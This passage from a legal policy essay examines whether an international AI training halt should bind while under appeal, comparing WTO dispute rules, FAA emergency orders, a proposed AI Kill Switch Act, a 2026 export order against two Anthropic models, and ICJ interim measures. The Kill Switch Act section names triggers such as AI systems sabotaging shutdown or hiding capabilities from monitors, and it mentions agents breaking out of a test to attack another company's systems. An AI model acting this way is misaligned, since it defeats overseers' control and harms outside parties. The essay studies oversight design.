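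No WTO body can order a state to suspend a contested measure during a dispute, because the DSU gives panels no power to grant interim relief, however serious the damage. In urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, the complaining state can ask for a panel after 20 days of consultations instead of 60, and the panel must work as fast as it can. The measure still stays in force during these faster proceedings.

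As Vidigal explains in *Remedies and Compliance*, the main result of a successful WTO claim is a finding that the other government must bring its measure into line with WTO rules. The winning state does not get damages, and the other government may have time to comply. According to the WTO Center's *The legal text of WTO dispute settlement*, if immediate compliance is impracticable, the two sides can agree on a "reasonable period" within 45 days of the report's adoption, or an arbitrator can set one within 90 days. The DSU suggests a maximum of 15 months for periods set by arbitrators.

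If the loser still hasn't complied when the period ends, the winner can negotiate for compensation, which the loser can refuse. The winner can also ask the DSB for permission to suspend concessions, which usually means raising its own tariffs on the loser's goods. These tariffs must match the harm the measure is still doing. The winner cannot raise them further to make up for harm done during the case.

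### American steel tariffs, 2002 to 2003

On 5 March 2002 President George W. Bush announced tariffs of up to 30% on several kinds of imported steel. They took effect on 20 March and were due to last three years. The tariffs were safeguards, temporary restrictions that WTO law allows when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, and seven other members argued that the United States had not met these conditions.

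The panel agreed with the complainants in July 2003. The United States appealed in August, and on 10 November the Appellate Body upheld the main findings. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, six days before the DSB adopted the reports.

By then, the unlawful tariffs had been in force for more than twenty of their planned thirty-six months, including almost five after the panel's report. Bush ended them only for future imports, and the complaining states received nothing for the sales their companies had lost. He said the tariffs had achieved their purpose by giving American steelmakers time to adjust. If he was right, the United States got most of what it wanted from the tariffs, even though they were unlawful.

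Still, the tariffs ended fifteen months early, probably in large part because of the prospect of retaliation. The EC had prepared extra duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports. Under the special rules for safeguards, it could apply them within days of the DSB's decision, without first giving the United States a reasonable period to comply. In an ordinary case, Bush could have asked for that period and perhaps kept the tariffs well into 2004.

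### The European moratorium on genetically modified crops

*EC–Biotech* is closer to an AI halt because it concerned a public authority holding back a new technology on safety grounds. From June 1999 the EC stopped approving new genetically modified crops and foods. Several member states had declared that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and applications stalled. Because no law required the halt, lawyers called it a *de facto* moratorium.

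The United States, Canada and Argentina brought their complaints in May 2003. The panel's report came out on 29 September 2006, more than seven years after the moratorium began. The panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approvals, in breach of the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. It did not decide whether genetically modified foods were safe, and it did not dispute that the EC could require approval before sale.

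By then the EC had begun approving products again, starting with a variety of maize in May 2004. The panel therefore told the EC to end the moratorium only if it was still in place. Nobody appealed, and the DSB adopted the report in November 2006.

The three complaining states recovered nothing for the years lost. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, in return for regular talks with the EC about biotechnology. In January 2008, the United States asked for permission to retaliate, then agreed to put the request on hold. The EU still reports to the DSB on its approvals. Its *Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, made almost twenty years after the panel's report, record that a vote on another modified maize had ended in "no opinion" and that the decision would go to a further committee.

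In the steel case the rule had protected a government helping its own industry, and here it protected governments that distrusted a new product. The rule favours whatever the defending state was already doing when the complaint arrived, whether cautious or reckless.

### An appeal suspends the panel's ruling

Under Article 16.4 of the DSU, the DSB adopts a panel's report within sixty days unless a party appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. American diplomats relied on this rule in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) to support two other governments that wanted more time to talk before the DSB considered a report. If a party appeals, the DSB cannot consider the report until the appeal is complete. Until then, the report binds nobody, the reasonable period for compliance does not begin, and the winner cannot retaliate.

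This automatic suspension did little harm while appeals were short. The DSU gives the Appellate Body 60 days, or 90 at most, and the steel appeal took about three months. Under the trade system that the WTO replaced in 1995, a losing state could stop the other members from adopting a panel report. The DSU replaced that veto with a right to appeal, and the suspension made up for the loss.

The veto has since returned, because WTO members appoint the Appellate Body by consensus and any one of them can block an appointment. The United States began doing so in 2017. Three Appellate Body members must hear each appeal, and the body fell below three on 11 December 2019, according to Murrill's report for the US Congress, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. The United States says the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that WTO members had never agreed to, and lists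 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused.

WTO members have not amended Article 16.4 to deal with the vacancies. A losing government can still appeal, and because no one can hear the appeal, the ruling stays suspended indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void."

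The director of the WTO's legal affairs division put the latest count of such appeals at 25, four of them in the past year, in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In its annual report, the WTO had already counted appeals in 25 disputes waiting at the end of 2022, so either governments have since withdrawn some appeals or the director counted differently, perhaps by leaving out those filed before the Appellate Body lost its third member.

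American tax credits for clean energy pay a bonus for using domestic products. On 30 January 2026, a panel found that these bonuses broke three WTO agreements, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026). The United States appealed in February to the Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States blocks new appointments. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that it did so again that month, for the 95th time. The bonuses can therefore continue, and China, which brought the case, has no adopted ruling to enforce. Naidu concludes that governments can run prohibited subsidies "without meaningful consequence".

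Governments that want the Appellate Body back have also used its absence. In its *Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*, the EU complained that Indonesia's appeal in a dispute over raw materials was "de facto blocking" a final result. The previous November, the EU had itself appealed against a panel report in another dispute with Indonesia. The EU defended its appeal by saying that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration in place of the missing appeal process, and that Indonesia had not accepted.

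Many losing governments do not appeal, as Mail & Guardian notes, and some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Others delay deciding whether to appeal. In November, China and Türkiye asked the Dispute Settlement Body to wait until 17 December to consider a July 2026 panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, so that neither has to appeal while they talk.

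The incentive to appeal is nevertheless strong. Pahis's *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (2024) links it to the rule on remedies. A losing state owes nothing for past violations and faces retaliation only after the appeal, so an appeal that nobody can hear spares it every consequence of losing. The prospect of such an appeal may also deter states from filing complaints. WTO members brought fewer disputes in 2022 than in any earlier year, and Bown and Mavroidis think, in *Things Have Changed* (2024), that such appeals must have played a part.

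### Mexico's proposals for interim and retrospective remedies

The delays were a problem long before the Appellate Body stopped working. In *Negotiations on Improvements and Clarifications of the Dispute Settlement Understanding* (2002), a contribution to the members' review of the DSU, Mexico argued that the system's main defect was how long an unlawful measure could last without consequence. Mexico said a government could keep such a measure "for free" throughout the case.

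Mexico looked at the disputes in which the two sides had returned to a panel to argue about whether the loser had complied. On average, 1,067 days passed between the creation of the first panel and the adoption of the report on compliance. Mexico estimated that the complaining state lost close to $370 million per case over three years, excluding a very large dispute about American tax breaks for exporters that would have raised the average to $2,049 million. The sample overstates the usual delay because disputes that return to a panel are the ones in which the loser resisted longest, but the calculation also leaves out the time before the first panel and the wait for permission to retaliate.

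Mexico proposed interim relief for damage that would be hard to repair. The complaining state could ask the panel to request that the defending state suspend its measure. If the defending state did not do so within, say, a month, the panel could in exceptional circumstances allow the complaining state to protect itself until the case ended, for instance by raising its own tariffs. If the measure proved lawful, or less harmful than expected, the complaining state would owe compensation for any excessive protection.

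Even under this proposal, a panel could only have asked a government to suspend its own law, and then let the other side respond. Mexico pointed out that trade law already allowed interim protection. For example, a government investigating whether foreign companies are selling goods at unfairly low prices may impose provisional duties before the investigation ends.

Mexico also wanted remedies to cover past losses. Members would have had to choose whether to count those losses from the day the measure began, from the request for consultations, or from the creation of the panel. If the biotech moratorium ended with the approval of May 2004, counting from its start would have covered almost five years of lost exports, compared with about one year from the request for consultations and less than nine months from the creation of the panel.

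Another proposal would have had arbitrators calculate the harm while the main case was still running, so that retaliation could begin as soon as the DSB adopted the report. Mexico thought this would encourage governments to comply at once. WTO members have adopted none of these ideas. Retrospective remedies alone would not solve the present problem, because a state cannot collect them under a ruling that the DSB cannot adopt.

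### Arguments for leaving the measure in force

Sovereignty is the most obvious reason for the present rule. Tariffs and food-safety bans are usually the work of elected governments, and many states would resist letting three trade specialists suspend them before hearing the whole case. The United States goes further on security measures. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) quotes the US position that the WTO system allows "rebalancing" without interfering with a member's judgement about its own security. On this view, a state harmed by a security measure should bring a non-violation claim, which asks for an adjustment without alleging a breach of the rules. A state that wins gets some trade advantage in return, and the security measure stays in force.

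The rule may also leave room for settlement. In a paper for the DSU review, the EC said the purpose of dispute settlement was to resolve disputes amicably and quickly, if possible during consultations. An order suspending the measure in the first weeks might make both sides less willing to compromise before they had properly talked. But as Mexico argued, a government that gains from every month of delay has little reason to settle quickly. Governments do still settle under the present rule, and the WTO official who counted the appeals into the void also counted three settlements in the past year.

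If filing a complaint could suspend a measure, a state might bring a weak case just to keep a rival's tariff or health rule out of force for two or three years. Mexico tried to prevent this by limiting relief to exceptional circumstances and making the complaining state pay if it was wrong. The present rule allows the opposite abuse, because a government can adopt a measure it expects to lose a dispute over and keep it until the case ends. For most trade measures, this is probably less harmful, since it mainly causes lost sales and a later government can reopen the market.

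### What "WTO practice" would mean for a training halt

A treaty might say that appeals against a halt should follow WTO practice. The table applies the two WTO rules to such an appeal.

| Situation | Halt treated like a national measure | Halt treated like a panel ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The appeal is pending | The halt binds | The halt does not bind |
| The appealing state wins | The halt ends, with nothing paid for lost time | The halt never takes effect |
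| The appealing state loses | The halt continues | The halt takes effect, possibly after a reasonable period to comply |
| The reviewing body has too few members to sit | The halt binds indefinitely | The halt never binds |

Under the right-hand column, the developer with a little over two months of training left could finish even within the ninety days that the DSU allows for an appeal. A reasonable period of fifteen months would be long enough to complete the whole four-month run more than three times.

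The phrase could also have a meaning that would be worse for anyone who wants the halt to work. In a WTO dispute, the measure that stays in force is something the defending state is doing. In a dispute about AI, that could easily be the training run itself, if the state has licensed or is funding it. The MIRI draft makes this reading more likely because its dispute procedure assumes that one state is accusing another of breaking the agreement. Under WTO rules, the accused state could let the run continue throughout the case. The complaining state could first request a panel after sixty days of consultations, when the developer would have about five days of training left. The defending state could block that first request, and the developer would finish before the panel existed.

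A drafter who wants the halt to bind during an appeal therefore has to specify that the halt stays in force. The WTO's reasons for its rule do little to support that choice. The sovereignty argument protects a national law from interference by an international body, but a training halt is an order from an international body, so the argument favours the appealing state. A stronger argument for a binding halt is that a finished model is hard to undo.

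Retaliation would also work poorly under a halt treaty. In trade, a government can answer an unlawful tariff with a tariff of its own. The equivalent under a halt treaty would be to free the complaining state from its own restrictions so that it could train a comparable system. This might restore the balance between the two states, but it would create a second dangerous system. If a government described its training run as a matter of essential security and offered only rebalancing, as the United States has proposed for trade, its rivals would face the same poor choice between leaving the run unanswered and training comparable systems themselves.

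The treaty also needs a rule for when the reviewing body has too few judges to hear an appeal. If the halt does not bind until the appeal ends, a state that wants to keep training has a reason to block the appointment of judges. If the halt binds during the appeal, a state that wants a rival's halt to become permanent has the same reason. One side therefore gains from an empty court under either WTO rule. The drafters could reduce this danger under either rule by letting judges stay until their successors arrive, or by having someone outside the dispute fill any seat that the parties leave empty for more than a few weeks.

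## Emergency halts that stay in force during rapid review

If a halt binds during the appeal, a short appeal reduces the losses of a developer that turns out to be right. Under American aviation law, an emergency order from the regulator binds at once, and the pilot or airline gets a ruling within weeks. Port authorities similarly keep unsafe ships in port while their owners appeal. In 2026, an American export-control order against two AI models and an AI bill before Congress included parts of this design.

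### Emergency orders in American aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics and airlines need to work, and it can suspend or revoke them. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2009), an appeal normally stays the FAA's order, so a pilot can keep flying until the NTSB decides. But if the FAA certifies that safety requires the order to take effect immediately, it remains in force during the appeal.

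According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the certificate holder must surrender the certificate as the order instructs, and has two days to file a petition disputing that there is an emergency. A judge rules on the petition within five days. The holder has ten days to appeal against the order. The hearing must finish within thirty days, and the Board must decide the whole appeal within sixty. The holder, who is the party harmed by delay, can waive the accelerated timetable to get more time to prepare.

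NTSB's *Practice and procedures* explains that the NTSB had no power to review the FAA's emergency findings until April 2000. Congress added the two-day petition after the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot. Inspectors watched him at an Oklahoma air show in 1992 and reported two months later that he had flown badly and looked frail. The doctors who examined him found him fit, but the FAA grounded him with support from two doctors who had never examined him.

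Petitions have rarely succeeded since. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, an article from late 2000, counted 24 petitions in the first six months, none of which succeeded. Six failed on procedural grounds, such as filing late or forgetting to attach the order. A lawyer for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) estimated in 2011 that about 5% of the hundreds of petitions filed by then had succeeded. The estimate is old and comes from a critic of the system, but it is consistent with the rule that judges apply.

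Under that rule, the judge must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true and decide only whether, on those facts, a stay would be likely to compromise safety. A pilot accused of flying drunk cannot use the petition to prove that he was sober. Asked for the article when he could ever grant a petition, William Fowler, the chief judge who heard all 24 of the early ones, said, "It would be hard to think of any."

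Two of Fowler's cases show how broad "emergency" became. In one, the FAA revoked a pilot's certificate because he had flown without a valid medical certificate about seventeen months earlier, though he had since renewed the medical certificate. Fowler held that "emergency" can describe a serious situation as well as an urgent one. In the other, an airline dispatcher had sent the FAA proof of her training and heard nothing for about five months, until the emergency order arrived. Fowler called the silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the emergency finding because he had to accept the FAA's claim that she could not prove her qualifications.

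The Board reconsidered the rule a decade later. Pilots' groups wanted judges to look at the evidence, and a transport union wanted the FAA to show that it was likely to win. The FAA replied that the timetable left judges no time for fact-finding. NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) proposed keeping the assumption but letting holders submit evidence about urgency. It described a pilot whom the FAA accused of walking out of a drug test. He had paid for another test at the same facility within about three hours and passed, and the judge granted his petition because he posed no immediate threat. The final rule also kept the assumption, according to AOPA's *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals*, and the Board said it lacked the resources for hearings on these petitions.

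Low success rates could mean that the orders are sound or that the review is weak. The best evidence on this is in *FAA's Use of Emergency Orders to Revoke or Suspend Operating Certificates* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Between fiscal years 1990 and 1997, the FAA closed 3,742 cases that began with an emergency order. About 77% ended in a suspension or revocation. The FAA dropped 170 cases, and 52 ended in a reversal. Most of the rest have no recorded outcome or ended when the certificate expired or the holder passed a new examination. So most of the orders held up, although many holders may never have appealed.

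But some orders were wrong, and a judge who must assume that an order's factual allegations are true cannot catch such errors early. The FAA revoked the air carrier Air Trek's certificate by emergency order. The Board later found the FAA's case unsupported and awarded the company its legal fees, but legal fees do not replace the business an airline loses while it is grounded.

The auditors also found that the FAA was often slow to issue emergency orders. In half the cases it took more than about four months after learning of a violation, and in some it took over two years. The pilot or mechanic could keep working in the meantime. A halting body that took four months to investigate would order the halt after the run in the opening example had finished, too late for any rule about appeals to help.

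The FAA also began using the emergency label more often after deciding in 1990 that it should generally revoke a certificate at once if the holder had shown a lack of qualification. Emergency revocations rose from 184 that year to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards. One FAA region used emergency orders in 38% of its certificate cases and another in 14%. In AOPA's *The FAA is Declaring Emergencies to Get Priority Handling from the NTSB* (2024), a lawyer at the pilots' association accuses the agency of using the label to avoid a rule against complaints more than six months old. He represents pilots, so he isn't neutral, but a label that makes orders bind immediately would tempt any regulator. If a treaty suspended ordinary halts on appeal and exempted emergencies, the halting body would probably call nearly every halt an emergency.

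### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), would apply a similar timetable to AI. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026. In early October, Perez wrote that Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI systems.

It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". These include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its capabilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm its compliance, which officials would check. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

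The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but its petition "does not stay such order". The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia.

The bill's time limits are similar to those in aviation law, but its protections are weaker. Aviation law gives the Board sixty days to decide an appeal, whereas the bill gives the company sixty days to go to court and sets no deadline for the court's decision. In the bill's five-day review, the official who issued the order also answers the petition against it, while a pilot gets a judge from another agency. An AI company would get no independent review until its case reached the D.C. Circuit. That court could probably stay the order while it considered the case, since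 American law generally lets courts postpone an agency's action to prevent irreparable harm, and the bill does not rule this out.

The bill would not cover the four-month training run, because a half-trained model has no customers. It applies only to systems that needed more than $100 million of computing to develop, that the company offers to outsiders, and that brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year, but the available actions, such as cutting off users or stopping the model from answering, would still be aimed at systems in use.

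Incidents during structured testing are excluded as well. Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion covers a case like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The bill's trigger is also easier to review than a trigger finding for a training halt would be. The bill requires that something has already happened, and a reviewer can check whether it did. A halting body would more often stop a run because of what the system might do later, so the developer could accept every test result and still dispute the prediction.

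### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

The United States had already used an export law to stop two AI models that summer. On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 had classifiers that detected risky requests and passed them to a weaker model.

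On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had ninety minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

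The government said that someone had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied while objecting that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It also complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

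The legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) examines it. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals. It also treated letting a foreigner use the model as an export. Under the department's earlier rules, an export of this kind requires releasing technology, and a user who types a question never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, as Anthropic has warned.

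Anthropic had few ways to get a quick ruling on the order. Export rules let a company appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce within 45 days, but the order stays in force unless he grants a stay, and he only has to decide within "a reasonable time". Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the general statute that lets courts review agencies, but a company can still try to argue in court that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing in part that using a model is not an export.

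| | Aviation emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act | Directive of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a challenge suspend the order? | No | No | No |
| Time to file the first challenge | 2 days | 48 hours | 45 days |
| Who rules on it | A judge at another agency | The Secretary who issued the order | A senior official in the same department |
| Deadline for that ruling | 5 days | 5 days | "A reasonable time" |
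| Deadline for the final ruling | 60 days | None | None |

The dispute ended without a court ruling. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method the government had identified. In the last week of June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

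The order lasted eighteen days, far less time than most court cases take, which is some evidence that a regulator and a developer can settle a technical dispute quickly when both want the product back. But the problem was unusually easy to fix, because a filter could block the one known method without changing the model. If a halting body thought that a half-trained model was becoming too capable, filtering its answers would not address the concern. The settlement also left the legal questions open, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

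A developer might also prefer to settle even when it thinks the order is unlawful, because its product stays unavailable while the case is in court. The Commerce Department therefore got its conditions without defending its letter before a judge. An international halting body would have the same advantage over a developer with a half-finished model, though rapid independent review would reduce it.

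### Two restrictions that courts lifted early

A court can also end an emergency restriction before it has heard the whole case. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. Oil was still flowing from the well in late May, when Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. The moratorium stopped work on 33 wells and blocked new permits in water deeper than 500 feet.

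Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued on 7 June. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman suspended the moratorium on 22 June. He thought it was probably arbitrary, because the government had not explained why one rig's failure showed that every other deepwater rig was an immediate danger. The department's report had also implied that outside experts endorsed the moratorium, when they had reviewed only other recommendations. Meanwhile, the moratorium was hurting businesses along the coast.

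The government asked the regional federal appeals court to restore the moratorium while it appealed. The court refused on 8 July, partly because the government had not shown that anyone was likely to start drilling in the meantime. Oil companies had good reason to wait, since moving a rig is expensive and a new order might stop it again. On 12 July Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued another, which was supported by more evidence and applied to rigs based on their drilling equipment instead of water depth. He lifted the second moratorium in October, several weeks early.

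Twenty days passed between the injunction and the new moratorium. That gap did little harm in the Gulf, but an AI developer that had saved its half-trained model could restart within hours once the halt was suspended. With about 65 days of training left, it would complete nearly a third of that in twenty days. If a reviewing body finds the reasons for a halt inadequate, it might therefore do better to give the halting body a few days to supply proper ones before suspending the halt.

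Feldman later held the department in contempt for reissuing the moratorium, but the appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had covered only the original order. Allowing a regulator to reissue an order makes sense if it has new evidence, but is harder to accept if it can defeat every ruling against it by issuing the same order under a new date. A treaty could let the halting body reissue a suspended halt only on evidence that the reviewing body has not considered, and could send the new halt to the same judges.

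Perez mentions the moratorium when he argues that existing institutions poorly handle catastrophes that develop too fast for an agency or court to build a record. Salazar had about five weeks before his first order, and his record was still thin. But the case also shows a benefit of early review, because Salazar produced a better-reasoned replacement moratorium within three weeks of losing.

That depended on Feldman explaining himself. In October 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Minnesota, gave no reasons when it paused a state law against AI "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. Elon Musk's AI company had asked for the pause, according to *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* (CBS News, 2026). Minnesota cannot tell from the order whether the judges objected to the whole law or to one clause that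 it could rewrite. Courts sometimes omit reasons when they are in a hurry. But in a dispute over a training halt, the halting body could learn from even half a page of reasons whether the fault lay in its tests, procedure or legal powers, and whether it could correct the fault before the developer finished training.

### What an international body could copy

The timetable is the easiest part of the aviation rules to copy. In the scenario below, the treaty applies those rules to the four-month training run. The petition comes two days after the halt, the ruling five days after the petition, and the final decision within seventy days of the halt.

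| Result | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|
| The panel suspends the halt after the petition | Finishes about a week late |
| The panel refuses, but the developer wins the appeal | Finishes about ten weeks late |
| The panel upholds the halt | The run stays half done |

Ten weeks would hurt a developer in a close race, but it is much shorter than both the year in the opening example and the seven-month lead that Finke attributes to the leading American models.

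These deadlines can be met only if judges are already in office when the halt is issued. The NTSB employs its judges permanently and assigns one when a petition arrives. A body that first had to choose arbitrators, as under the Chicago Convention, could spend all seventy days on appointments. The judges would also need technical staff with security clearance and access to the developer's systems. An aviation hearing usually takes a day or two and often concerns a question such as whether a pilot took a drug test. A dispute over what a half-trained model might learn to do would take longer, and sixty days may be too few.

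The reviewer should also be separate from the body that ordered the halt, as the NTSB is in aviation. The Kill Switch Act lacks this separation because petitions go to the Secretary. An appeal under the MIRI draft would be closer to the Kill Switch Act's petition, since it would go to the Executive Council, which supervises the body that orders halts.

It would be a mistake to copy the aviation rule that judges must assume the regulator's facts are true. Pilots can at least expect a full hearing soon, at which the FAA's findings of fact do not bind the Board. A developer appealing a halt would usually argue mainly that the trigger finding is wrong, so a panel that had to assume the finding was right would have almost nothing to decide in the first week. The panel could not repeat all the tests in five days, but it could check whether the testers examined the right version of the model, whether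 the results reach the treaty's threshold, and whether the halting body has explained why the danger cannot wait for the full appeal. A developer might then win early by showing that there is no immediate threat, as the pilot with the second drug test did. For instance, if the alarm came from one experimental part of the run, the developer could show that it had already removed that part.

The U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* also requires an emergency railway order to explain how the railway can get it lifted. A training halt could usefully do the same by setting out the conditions from the start, such as a particular test result or a secure place to store the weights. Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what would satisfy the government. The railway order expires after thirty days if a review is still unfinished, unless the Transportation Secretary confirms in writing that the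 emergency continues. Automatic expiry would be risky for a training halt, because a state could try to delay the review until the thirtieth day. The treaty could instead require the halting body to publish an updated justification every month and keep the halt in force while it does so.

The halting body could also lift a training halt in stages, much as Mythos 5 returned to use in stages. It might first let the developer run safety tests on the saved model without training it further. If the results were reassuring, it could allow a short period of training under inspection before lifting the halt completely. The developer would be able to resume some work before the final ruling, and the judges would have newer evidence.

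The penalties are harder to copy. The FAA and the Secretary of Homeland Security can rely on American police, prosecutors and courts. An international body would have to rely on the state where the developer is based, and that state may be the one appealing. If the treaty gave inspectors access, the body could send them to check that the chips are idle, but it could not collect $20 million a day from a company whose government refused to help.

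National courts could also interrupt a halt during review. To stop a developer, its government would probably have to issue an order under its own law, and the developer could ask a local judge to suspend that order, as Hornbeck did. Even if the international halt remained binding under the treaty, the company would obey its own court, and its government would be in breach. Several constitutions would not let a legislature bar such claims entirely. A treaty could still require each state to send all challenges to one court, as the Kill Switch Act would do with the D.C. Circuit, and to give that court a deadline. It could also require the national order to stay in force until the international panel's first ruling, which would take a week on the aviation timetable.

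## Interim orders by the ICJ and other international courts

The current draft AI treaties do not say whether a halt binds during an appeal. Under a treaty with that gap, a state that wanted to resume training could ask an international court for a temporary order, as could a state that wanted training to stay stopped. These courts mostly decide such requests case by case. Over the past fifty years, states have asked them to stop nuclear tests, a bridge, two pulp mills, a fishing programme and work on an oilfield before the judges ruled on whether these were lawful.

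### The test at the ICJ

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute lets the Court order provisional measures when circumstances require them "to preserve the respective rights of either party". The judges have gradually turned this phrase into a test. One of them listed its conditions in a separate statement on a dispute between Mexico and Ecuador, published by the International Court of Justice (2024):

- The Court must appear, at first sight, to have jurisdiction over the case. Lawyers call this prima facie jurisdiction.
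- The rights that the requesting state claims must be plausible.
- The measures it requests must have a link to those rights.
- There must be urgency, meaning a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

A request must meet all of these conditions. Unlike the EU courts' test, this one has no separate step for weighing the balance of interests, but the judges can shape an order to protect both sides.

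The Court added the plausibility condition in 2009. At first, a state only had to show that the right it claimed might exist in law. The judges have since also asked whether the other state's conduct might breach that right. In a dispute over a halt, they might therefore make an initial assessment of the trigger finding within weeks of a request for interim orders.

Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025) criticises the judges for applying the test selectively in three recent orders, including the one on Mexico's request against Ecuador. Ecuadorian police had stormed Mexico's embassy in Quito. After Ecuador promised to protect the building, the Court saw no urgency and refused the request. A government facing a request about a training run could likewise promise to leave the model untouched until the judgment.

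### Whether states obey

For decades the Court did not say whether its interim orders were binding. In the English text of Article 41, the Court may "indicate" measures, which sounds like advice, while in the French text the measures must be taken.

In June 2001 the ICJ held that an interim order it had made in a death-penalty case was binding. Arizona had been about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, although its officials had not told him in time of his right to contact his consulate. Germany went to the Court on 2 March 1999, the evening before the execution. Within about a day the Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep him alive until the final judgment, but Arizona executed him anyway. The Court reasoned in 2001 that it could not do its job if a party were free to destroy the disputed right before the judgment.

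States have requested more of these orders since then, according to Saengkrai and Yüksel's *The LaGrand effect*, but states often disobey them. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts compliance at about half of cases since 2001. States have always filed a compliance report when the Court ordered one. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives a similar overall compliance rate and describes it as declining.

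Orders to stop something are also harder to get. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *ICJ Rules Israel Must Take Immediate Measures to Protect Palestinians in Gaza* describes an analysis of 49 earlier cases. The Court granted at least one measure in most of them, but was less likely to do so when the request included ending military action. In January 2024 it ordered Israel to allow humanitarian aid into Gaza, but did not order it to stop fighting.

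In March 2022 the ICJ issued a binding order for Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia did not comply. Two years later the Court decided that it had no jurisdiction over the claims on which the order rested.

The Court can do little when a state disobeys an interim order. It can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Council's special power to enforce ICJ judgments covers interim orders. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) explains that since 2 February 2026 an amended rule has let the Court publish the reports that states file on interim orders. Outsiders can see a military offensive but not whether a data centre is training a model, so a public report on a training halt might be useful if inspectors could check it.

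### The French nuclear tests

Between 1966 and 1972 France repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere at Mururoa, a Pacific atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. In 1973 it was preparing more tests and would not tell Australia their dates or size. Australia took France to the ICJ on 9 May and asked for the tests to stop immediately.

In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973), the International Court of Justice issued an interim order 44 days after Australia requested one, by eight votes to six. Australia argued that the fallout did irreparable harm, while France replied that Australia's own radiation advisers had repeatedly found no danger to health. The judges did not try to settle this, but noted that the evidence, including reports by a UN scientific committee, did not "exclude the possibility" that Australia might prove irreparable damage. On that basis they told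 France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory, a narrower order than Australia had requested.

France had refused to take part. When it accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1966, it excluded disputes about "activities connected with national defence". Australia relied first on a 1928 treaty that France considered no longer in force. The judges thought that Australia had shown a possible basis for jurisdiction, and left the final decision on that question for later.

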